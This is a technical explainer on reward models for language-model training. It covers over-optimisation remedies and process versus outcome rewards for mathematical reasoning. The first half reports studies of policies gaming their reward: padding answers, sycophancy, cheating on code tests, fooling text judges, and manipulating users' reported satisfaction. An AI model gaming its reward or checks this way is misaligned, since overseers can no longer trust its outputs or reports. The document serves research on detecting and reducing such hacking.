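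Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did better than ensembles with shared pretraining. When a single reward model picked the best of several summaries, a larger reward model preferred the result to the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. An ensemble with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. But pretraining five models is very expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs, such as one network with several output layers or the average of several models' parameters, but these lose some of the independence that made the separate models useful.

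Even separate pretraining didn't protect against errors that every model shared. If all three models in the example above had scored the strange answer 5.0, the variance would have been zero and every rule would have chosen it. In the human comparisons for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. A policy trained against an ensemble wrote lists in about half of its answers. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward models scored factual accuracy instead, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers, which gave it fewer chances to make errors.

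Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about close calls, but can all agree on a wrong score for answers far from their training data. Using different model families may help with some errors. Wang, Du and colleagues' Qwen-based and Llama-based reward models learned from the same comparisons and rewarded different bad habits, so each might offset some of the other's mistakes. But both gave roughly the same score to an answer whether or not it repeated a user's false suggestion, which combining them wouldn't have corrected.

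### Fresh labels

A more direct remedy is to ask people to compare answers that the policy now writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new proxy on the labels and a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence.

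Pooling the labels from every round worked best. This gave the later reward models up to four times as much data, which would probably have helped even without fresh answers. But reward models trained on only the latest round's labels also did much better than the first, despite having no more data, so some of the benefit must have come from labelling fresh answers. The gains became small after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four.

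Restarting the policy from its original state in each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from that round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting loses some of the gain that Gao and colleagues' formula predicts from splitting a run into stages, because the formula assumes that each stage builds on the last.

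Labelling typical answers from the starting policy can miss the errors that training will exploit. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show this with a simple model. There is one good answer and, say, 100 bad ones that the judge overrates. The starting policy produces a bad answer only once in 1,000 tries, and each label corrects the judge's score for the labelled answer alone. By their formulas, even 71,000 labels on the starting policy's answers would almost certainly leave some bad answers overrated, and hard optimisation would find them. About 1,500 labels are enough if the developer takes answers from a policy already trained on the faulty judge's scores, with extra weight on the rarer ones.

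Real reward models generalise from one corrected answer to similar ones, so the true gap should be smaller. The method also requires first training a policy against the faulty judge to find out which answers to label. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, though, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that labelling the answers their method selected reduced reward hacking, while labelling the starting policy's answers did not.

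*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a move towards updating the reward model throughout training. Its own method does this without new labels, by using the reward model's current scores to sort the policy's answers into good and bad examples. This keeps the reward model trained on the kind of answers the policy currently writes, but it can't easily correct an exploit that the reward model already scores highly.

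Wang, Du and colleagues tested spot checks during training. The policy usually received the proxy reward, but a random share of its answers received the gold reward instead, minus a penalty if the proxy reward was too far above the gold reward. They varied the share while holding the average penalty constant, so checking ten times as many answers meant penalties a tenth as large. Raising the share from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate by about 4 points, while rare checks with large penalties were barely better than no checks.

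They interpret this as evidence that certain punishment deters better than severe punishment. A simpler explanation is that the policy received the true reward ten times as often. Either way, human checks at that rate would be expensive. Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so checking 20% would take over 61,000 judgements per run, and training would have to wait for them. Checking only suspicious answers was no more efficient per check, and early signs suggested that policies learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered one.

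### Known biases and unknown exploits

A developer who knows what the reward model gets wrong can remove that bias directly. ODIN, a method for length bias, trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output. This can work well for the bias it targets, but Wang, Du and colleagues found that length accounted for only 14% to 30% of their policies' undeserved reward. Formatting accounted for up to 35% with one reward model and at most 4% with the other. Length and the other habits they could detect with simple rules explained at most about half of the undeserved reward.

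In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train one model, the Hacker, to find exploits and another, the Auditor, to detect them. The Hacker is a policy trained to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good. As the Hacker finds new exploits, the Auditor learns to recognise them.

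When they train the policy they want to use, they multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability. With a power of 2, a reward of 4 becomes 3.24 if the probability is 0.9, and 0.16 if it is 0.2. The rewards have to be positive, because shrinking a negative reward would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues compared this with other remedies on three kinds of task. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the results were:

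| Training method | Answer length, in tokens | Sycophancy | Cheating on code tests | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 142 | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Standard PPO | 341 | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| KL penalty | 261 | 53.8% | 43.7% | 70.1 |
| Mean of several reward models | 219 | 49.8% | 40.6% | 66.9 |
| ODIN | 192 | 48.4% | 38.2% | 67.2 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 184 | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
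| Auditor | 157 | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The other remedies all reduced hacking but also lowered helpfulness, as measured in the sycophancy experiment, while the Auditor preserved nearly all of it. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers gave part of the benefit, so the discovered exploits were useful on their own.

The Auditor still missed many cheating programs, and what it learned didn't always transfer. An Auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padded answers, but not much better than chance at detecting cheating on code tests. The method also needs an independent way to confirm which training answers are good, and it doesn't correct faults in the human preferences themselves, as Beigi and colleagues acknowledge. The Auditor is a learned model too, and it stays fixed during the final training, so a longer or more capable search might find its weaknesses.

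### Written critiques and rubrics

A critique-writing reward model describes an answer's strengths and faults before it gives a score or verdict. This lets it use more computation on a hard case, and a developer can read the critique to see what went wrong.

A model that checks answers for exploits can detect many of them. Beigi and colleagues took 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores from their reward model. The reward model's average scores were 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, while GPT-4, which saw only the text, gave them 0.78 and 0.34. The reward model could hardly have separated the two groups, because the researchers had chosen answers that it scored highly, but the result shows that a second model can catch exploits that the reward model misses.

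A policy can still learn to fool a judge that reads the text, however, as Ackermann and colleagues' policies did on school maths problems.

A rubric divides the judgement into separate requirements, such as "names the product" and "stays under 100 characters". A language model can check each item, or a program can if the requirement is exact. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, wrote a checklist for each instruction and compared training on checklist scores with training on scores from existing reward models. Checklists were the only method that improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five benchmarks. The gains included 6 points on InFoBench, which tests whether answers meet detailed requirements and so suits checklists especially well, and 3 points on Arena-Hard, which uses more open-ended requests.

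People can also read and edit a rubric. In several experiments, Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the judge by rewriting its criteria using the true labels. But a rubric covers only the qualities its writers thought to include, and some, such as wit or tact, are hard to break into separate criteria. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses a preference reward model as its main reward for open-ended tasks, where no program can verify the answer.

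### Several rewards at once

Separate scores have to be combined before the policy can train on them, which creates another way for training to fail, because the total can rise while one of the scores falls. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems using the sum of three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the required format and staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

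None of the three rewards was faulty, but together they gave 2 points to a short, correctly formatted wrong answer and only 1 to a correct answer that ran too long and broke the format. Format and length are also easier to learn than mathematics. As the policy wrote more of these short answers, fewer of its groups of attempts contained a correct one, and GRPO can't learn correctness from a group in which every answer is wrong. Accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 26.0% before training to 6.8% after.

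Doubling the weight on correctness relative to the format and length rewards helped only partly. Under those weights, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements gets the same total reward as a correct answer that fails both. Average accuracy over three maths benchmarks rose from 37.5% to 45.9%, still below the model's 55.9% before any training.

Yuan and colleagues therefore adjust the weights during training. Their method raises a reward's weight if its average is lower than the others', it varies a lot, or it has stopped improving. This brought average accuracy to 60.7% and AIME accuracy to 32.0%. The format score fell from 94.4 to 70.2, partly because longer solutions more often hit the length limit. That loss is acceptable if correct answers matter most, but the method favoured correctness only because that reward lagged. If the lagging reward came from a bad reward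 model, the method would give that model more influence. Adjusting the weights improved the average score by less than 1 point when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores from a learned reward model, which tend to rise together.

### Delaying the decline and raising the peak

KL penalties and early stopping mainly delay or prevent the decline. They can preserve gains that would be lost if training continued without them, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments they didn't raise the best gold reward a policy could reach. Chi-squared penalties have a stronger guarantee, though the evidence that they raise that maximum for language models is weak.

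The remedies with the strongest evidence of raising the peak make the reward more accurate on the answers that training produces. Fresh labels do this directly, and pooling them across rounds works best. Ensembles also improve accuracy if their members make different mistakes, and the Auditor improves it for the kinds of exploit it has learned to recognise. Gradient regularisation adds no information about what people want, but it beat a tuned KL penalty in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, probably because many of the exploits there were sharp peaks in the reward. Adjusting the weights of several rewards can also raise the peak when each reward is sound. The evidence that written critiques improve detection is stronger than the evidence that they raise the peak. Checklists have produced better policies, mainly on tasks whose requirements people can write down. When a task has a known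 answer, developers can check against that answer instead of using a learned reward model.

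## Why reward the steps and not only the answer?

Suppose a policy has to solve the equation 2x − (x − 3) = 10 and writes:

> So 2x − x − 3 = 10.
>
> So x − 3 = 10.
>
> So x = 10 − 3 = 7.

The answer is right, since 14 − 4 = 10, but the policy made two sign errors that cancel. The first line should have +3 instead of −3, and the last line should have added 3 to 10 instead of subtracting it. A program that checks only the answer gives this solution full reward, so training makes both errors more likely. When the policy later has to solve just x − 3 = 10, the second error will give it 7 instead of 13.

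Answer-only rewards can also discourage the policy from improving, because correcting only one of its two mistakes lowers the reward. If it learns to finish correctly but still mishandles the brackets, it will answer 13 to the original equation and receive no reward. With step rewards, the policy would lose credit at the first line, where the solution went wrong.

### Locating the mistake

Lightman and colleagues think their PRM did well mainly because step labels make credit assignment easier, which means working out which steps led to the result. On a hard problem, most of a model's solutions contain an error, so learning only that another one is wrong adds little. Step labels also show where the first error is and that the steps before it were correct.

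Marking the first mistake in a solution can give much more information than marking only whether the answer is right. Suppose 5% of the solutions to a problem are right, and the first mistake in each of the others is equally likely to be in any of ten steps. An answer label then carries about 0.29 bits of information, because it is nearly always "wrong". (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) Adding the position of the first mistake raises this to about 3.4 bits, twelve times as much. In practice, mistakes are less evenly spread, which reduces the gain. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians marked the first error in thousands of model-written solutions, and a large share of the errors came in the early steps.

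### Right answers for the wrong reasons

An answer-only reward gives a rigorous derivation and a lucky guess the same credit, as *PAPO* (2026) notes. How much this matters depends on how often faulty reasoning produces a right answer. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, had at least one faulty step. The share was 18.8% on MATH, which contains competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

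These figures come from open models available in 2024. The experts also counted a missing justification as an error, so some of the solutions they marked faulty were incomplete rather than false. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts couldn't agree on them. Even so, the rate rose with difficulty for every model they tested.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning by type. One kind simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two 6s. Another assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the triangle in the question. In a "miracle step", the right result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it.

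Mang and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes recalled the answer from pretraining. They made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's reasoning had contained miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had been faulty in other ways. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since some answers may just be easier to guess.

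They also tested stronger models on 32 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved only through faulty reasoning. Four of GPT-5's 29 right answers had faulty reasoning, as did 12 of o4-mini's 25 (both models date from 2025). They chose the problems to provoke such errors, so these rates are higher than the models' usual ones. Still, the results show that even a model that is good at mathematics can reach right answers through faulty reasoning.

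Rewarding the reasoning reduced the problem. Mang and colleagues trained one model with rewards for correct answers and another with rewards for the whole solution, scored against a rubric written for each problem. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem from the 2024 AIME competition. The first model produced at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution for 26.7% of the problems, and the second did so for 62.6%. Across their tests, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and also judged the solutions, but a check against human judgements found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

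This is evidence for rewarding reasoning, but not necessarily for rewarding each step, because the rubric score covered the whole solution. A PRM can avoid rewarding a lucky answer only if it detects the faulty step. Mang and colleagues tested an existing PRM on this task, and it scored 0.38, where 1 is perfect detection. Their rubric-based model scored 0.69.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns nothing from a question when every attempt at it earns the same reward. If the policy has probability p of solving a problem and makes G attempts, the chance of this is

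> pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. For a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts provide no signal. Using 64 attempts reduces this to 53%, at four times the cost. If the policy solves the problem only 0.1% of the time, 94% of groups of 64 still provide none.

Step scores can distinguish between failed attempts. If one attempt goes wrong on line two and another on line nine, the policy can learn to begin more like the second attempt. *VeriGate* uses step scores only when the answer rewards are uninformative, so a learned model's errors don't affect questions for which a program already provides a signal.

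*PAPO* reports that the share of samples with no signal rose from about 40% to 69% as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answer rewards. The share grows as the model improves because more groups contain only right answers, which makes them uninformative. Step scores could still help in those groups by separating careful solutions from careless ones.

However, a policy can learn something without step labels from a group of answers that are all wrong. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives each of these answers a negative advantage, which makes them less likely and shifts probability to alternatives. The penalty also applies to any good steps in the failed attempts, and it doesn't show which alternatives are better.

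### Reasoning that people can follow

People can only approve steps they understand, so rewarding approved steps favours reasoning that people can follow. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with rewarding results alone, which may lead a model to a strategy that works but nobody can explain. In education, for example, a right answer with confusing working is of little use to a student.

This need for understanding is also a drawback. A computer can measure a chip design's area and power consumption, but judging each design decision takes an expert, and experts may not know which decisions are best. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding outcomes when there is a reliable and complete way to measure them, and rewarding steps otherwise.

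They also argue that step feedback removes a reason to tamper with the reward. An assistant trained to maximise its users' satisfaction could get more reward by steering them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead judges each action when it happens, a later change in the user's wishes does not change that action's reward. The argument fails if the step labels depend on results, as many automatic labels do. Whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes down is a separate question.

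### The first comparison

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback for language models, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. One version of the model learned from right answers alone, after seeing five worked examples in its prompt. Another learned to imitate human-written solutions, which teaches each step.

They used a simple form of reinforcement learning that ran for five rounds. In each round, the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem and learned to imitate the ones the program selected, based on either whether the answer was right or the ORM's score. With a PRM, the program instead built each solution one step at a time, choosing the best of 96 candidates for each step.

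At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose the final one. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions with right answers:

| Training | Chooser | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
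| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then ORM rewards | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM rewards | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models trained on answers alone got almost as many answers right as models trained to imitate human solutions, and they needed far less labelling. The quality of the reasoning differed much more. The best model trained on answers alone had a reasoning error rate of 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for the model trained by reinforcement learning with step rewards. In one solution, a model trained on answers alone reached the right number after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

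Imitation accounts for much of this gap. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained only on right answers had a reasoning error rate of 3.7% when the ORM chose its solutions. The measurements are also noisy. The 12.4% is the average of 2.1%, which counts only errors that both raters marked, and 22.8%, which counts errors that either rater marked. For the step-rewarded model, these two figures are 0.5% and 7.1%.

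Surprisingly, the model rewarded by the ORM did as well as the one rewarded by the PRM, with a reasoning error rate of 3.4%. The ORM had apparently learned to recognise sound reasoning, even though it was trained only on answer labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the answer labels.

Part of the explanation may be that a solution with a wrong answer often begins with several good lines. The answer label marks those lines as incorrect, but similar lines also appear in successful solutions, so the ORM learns to score them highly. But the pattern was similar for the final line alone, so this can't be the whole explanation. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it is easier for the ORM to recognise a sound step than to solve the problem and compare answers.

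This also explains why the ORM could be a better reward than the answer check it was trained to predict. Among models that had never imitated human solutions, the reasoning error rate was 12.4% after training with rewards for right answers and 5.5% after training with the ORM's scores. The answer check accepts a solution that reaches the right answer by luck, while the ORM may give it a low score because the steps look wrong.

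The result may not carry over to other subjects. In school mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so answer labels contain a lot of information about the steps. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, for example when manipulating a user raises their reported satisfaction. The comparison between the ORM and the PRM was also limited, because the PRM started as a copy of the ORM and then learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

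### 800,000 step labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested step labels on a much larger scale. They paid people to label steps in solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. For about 95% of the data, they stopped at the first negative step, because later labels would be hard to interpret. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is really 3 and then does valid algebra with 2, it isn't clear whether the later lines are correct. Stopping there also made the comparison with answer labels fairer, because the only extra information in the step labels was the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution.

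Lightman and colleagues had people label solutions that ended in a wrong answer but got high scores from the current PRM, because labelling obvious failures would have wasted people's time. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so the labels were sure to correct an error. The researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels and repeated the process ten times.

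They estimated the benefit of this selection on much smaller models, using the finished PRM instead of people to label the data. Labelling a convincing solution was worth about as much as labelling 2.6 randomly chosen ones. In these tests, retraining the model that selected the solutions was unstable and brought no further gain.

The large PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH test problems when choosing among many solutions to each. An ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over it grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The PRM also did better on 234 questions from exams published after the model's pretraining data was collected. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

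The large models were trained on different solutions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their results came from the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small models on identical solutions with three kinds of label. The first came from checking the answer. The second came from the large PRM's judgment of the whole solution, which removes many lucky answers, and the third from its judgment of each step. Results improved from the first kind to the second and again from the second to the third, so both rejecting lucky answers and locating mistakes appear to help.

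These experiments tested only how well reward models choose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning. A reward model that chooses well can still be a poor training reward, and *RewardBench 2* found a much weaker link between benchmark scores and PPO results. The solutions here came from a fixed model, whereas a policy in training can learn to produce steps that the PRM overrates. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) says researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning needs PRMs.

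Lightman and colleagues also graded each chosen solution only by its final answer, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how often the reasoning was sound. They describe their result as a negative alignment tax, meaning that a method they consider safer also performs better. Their experiments support the claim that it performs better for choosing solutions, but they did not test whether it is safer.

### Why the two studies differ

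Uesato and colleagues found little difference between an ORM and a PRM in how many answers were right, while Lightman and colleagues found a large one. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the Uesato study as focused on training the policy rather than on checking solutions at test time. That difference in focus can't be the main explanation, because Uesato and colleagues also used their reward models to choose solutions, with an error rate of 14.1% for the PRM and 14.8% for the ORM.

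Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the amount of data, since they had step labels on nearly 50 times as many solutions. Their small-scale results suggest that training on a few step labels works about as well as training on many answer labels, and that step labels give better results than answer labels as the number of step labels grows.

The problems differed too. In *ProcessBench*, right answers with a faulty step were much rarer on GSM8K than on MATH. An answer label on GSM8K is therefore almost a label for the reasoning too, so the PRM has less to add. These rates come from other models, so they don't show exactly how many lucky answers either study's ORM learned from. Nobody has separately varied the amount of data, the difficulty and the model in the original experiments, so we don't know how much each contributed to the difference.

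### Are step labels statistically necessary?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenge the idea that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards. They start with a fixed collection of attempts, each with a known total reward but no step rewards. They then fit a function that scores individual steps so that each attempt's scores add up to its total. A developer can then train a policy on these step scores.

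They prove a limit on how wrong this function can be about the average reward of any new policy:

> error ≤ constant × √(H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

N is the number of attempts in the data, H is the number of steps in each, |R| is the number of scoring functions being considered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some situation and how often that happens in the data. Learning from step rewards also requires good coverage, so Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcome feedback is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in H.

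The method can work even if errors cancel on some routes, as when a function overrates one step and underrates another by the same amount, leaving the total right. If many routes lead through the same situation, such as a position on a game board, each beginning can combine with many endings. Errors that cancel on one route then usually produce wrong totals on others, so they can be detected from the data. Errors that cancel on every route don't matter, because every total is still right.

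Covering single actions is a much weaker requirement than covering whole attempts. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between two options, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the new policy always takes the first option. At each choice, the new policy takes the first option twice as often as the data policy, so C = 2, but it produces the full sequence of 20 first options about a million times as often.

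For a language model, the situation normally includes all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same situation. In the example above, C would then be about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they apply their results to token-level DPO. The theorem still holds, but the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data with either kind of feedback. The theorem would be more useful if a model could treat different pieces of text as equivalent, for example when two derivations reach the same equation.

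Coverage also fails when nearly every attempt fails. If the policy that produced the data solves a problem once in 10,000 tries and the new policy always solves it, C is at least 10,000 under the same view of text. If the data contain no successes, the method can't learn anything useful from their totals. The theorem therefore doesn't refute the argument that step labels can help when every attempt fails.

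Polynomial factors can also be large in practice. In the bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study a related problem, where a model learns from correct examples instead of rewards. They show that the number of examples needed doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning if the examples include all of it. With only the final answers, the number can grow in proportion to the length, though for some kinds of problem it grows more slowly or not at all. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' result, because growth in proportion to length is polynomial.

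The theorem also assumes that the outcome measures what the developer wants. If the only goal is a right answer, the solution with two sign errors should get full reward, and more data won't change that. The theorem addresses the difficulty of assigning credit but doesn't solve the problem of lucky answers. A developer who wants sound reasoning needs some information about the reasoning, whether from step labels, a rubric or an ORM that happens to have learned it.

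Jia and colleagues' main result covers data collected in advance, but a policy in reinforcement learning usually keeps producing new attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the analysis to that case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. With good coverage, outcome feedback is again almost as efficient as step feedback. But they also construct two-step problems where the number of attempts needed to learn from only the total reward grows at least exponentially in d, the number of parameters in the reward. With step rewards, it grows at most roughly as the square of d. They designed these problems to be hard, so a gap this large is possible but may not occur in mathematics or programming.

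Jia and colleagues suggest that any advantage of step feedback in practice probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. Those limits still matter to developers. Standard GRPO, for example, doesn't infer step rewards from total rewards. The ORM in Uesato and colleagues' experiments came closer to the approach the theory supports, since it learned to recognise good steps from answer labels alone.

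## What should a step's score measure, and where do the labels come from?

A step's score can measure correctness (whether the step is right), value (how likely the solution is to succeed from that point), or progress (how much the step changed that likelihood). The same step can score high on one of these and low on another.

Suppose a policy has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Starting from the question alone, it reaches the right answer, 5,050, in six of eight attempts. Then suppose it writes, "Add them one at a time: 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10." From there, only two of eight continuations reach 5,050, because 96 additions remain and a single mistake makes the total wrong.

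| Target | Score of the step |
| --- | --- |
| Correctness | 1, since every sum is right |
| Value | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| Progress | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 |

A wrong step can also have a high value. If the policy writes that the numbers form 49 pairs (there are 50), it may still finish with 5,050 most of the time because it has memorized this famous answer. Anyone who will rely on the reasoning needs to know about that mistake, but a developer who only wants right answers may care more about value or progress.

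### Marking the first error

Human labellers usually judge whether a step is correct. Those who labelled PRM800K mostly stopped at the first mistake, and the experts who labelled ProcessBench marked only the first one. The ProcessBench experts found it hard to agree, even though Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical training and gave them reference solutions. Of the solutions to Omni-MATH problems kept in the benchmark, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of those with errors, compared with 80.1% of those without.

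ProcessBench uses these marks to test models. A model reads each of 3,400 solutions and either identifies the first faulty step or reports that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and sound solutions. For example, accuracies of 60% and 90% give an F1 of 72. A model that approves everything scores 0 because its accuracy on flawed solutions is 0%.

Marking only the first error works less well for models that notice and fix their own mistakes. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore score whether the reasoning contains an unresolved error. For each step, their model predicts a probability of breaking sound reasoning and a probability of repairing broken reasoning. If p is the probability that the reasoning was sound before the step, then

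> p after the step = p × (1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair

If an earlier mistake has reduced p to 0.2, and the next step has a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, the score recovers to 0.83. This design also lets answer labels train the step scores, since the last step's score should match the final result. Trained on step labels from a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of answer labels, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 using only the step labels and 56.2 using only the answer labels. Removing the possibility of repair lowered F1 by only 1.3 points, perhaps because the task in ProcessBench is only to find the first error.

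### Labels from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human markers with the method in the example above, a form of Monte Carlo estimation (estimating a quantity by random sampling). They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model finish it eight times, and compared each final answer with the known one. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise. The step that adds the numbers one at a time gets a soft label of 0.25 and a hard label of 1.

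Both labels are rough estimates. With eight continuations, a success rate of 25% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The hard label depends even more on luck. If 5% of the continuations from a wrong step reach the right answer, at least one of four will do so 19% of the time, and at least one of eight 34% of the time. This is consistent with a check by Wang, Li and colleagues, who marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels from four continuations agreed with their marks 86% of the time, and labels from more continuations agreed less often.

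Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained PRMs on the hard labels. To test them, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Their PRM picked a solution with the right answer for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to having four times as much data, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from a GPT-4 model, whose solutions differ from those of the open models they tested.

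The main drawback is the amount of computation required. A ten-step solution needs 80 continuations. Yuan, Li and colleagues calculated in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an ORM.

### The Qwen team's comparison

Alibaba's Qwen team reported disappointing results from its own attempts to follow this recipe in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The team trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources. The first two sources labeled the same 860,000 solutions, and the third was PRM800K, with about 264,000 training examples. The team tested each PRM on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions across seven sets of problems.

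| Source of labels | Right answers, best of 8 | Average F1 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuations | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Best-of-8 and ProcessBench rank the label sources in opposite orders. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM loses credit if it rejects a correct answer because the reasoning is faulty. But the best-of-8 results differ by only one point, while the gaps on ProcessBench are much larger. Majority voting also beat all three PRMs on best-of-8, with 66.2%.

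Continuation labels did best on easy problems and worst on hard ones. On a hard problem, the model that writes the continuations often gets the wrong answer even when it starts from a correct step, and it sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on these labels approved only 41.3% of sound solutions and found the first error in 12.7% of flawed ones.

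Some of this failure comes from using a value to measure correctness. A sound step towards a hard problem's answer can have a value of 0.1, and any fixed cut-off above that will mark it as an error. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies each step by how much the score changed across it, which measures progress, rather than by the level of the score alone.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter cut-offs for the labels, such as requiring at least half of the continuations to succeed. The PRM did best on both tests under the most lenient rule, which labels a step correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, and it did worse as the cut-off got stricter.

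To fix this, they kept a solution only if the continuations and a language-model judge put the first error in the same place, which left about 40% of the solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the continuation labels. They trained PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters on 1.5 million filtered solutions, reaching F1 scores of 73.5 and 78.3.

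These PRMs were also better at catching faulty reasoning that led to a right answer. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter model found the faulty step 53.9% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the best PRM from another developer and 3.8% for one that the Qwen team trained on the Math-Shepherd data. The Qwen team also created ProcessBench, so other groups' tests of these models are especially useful.

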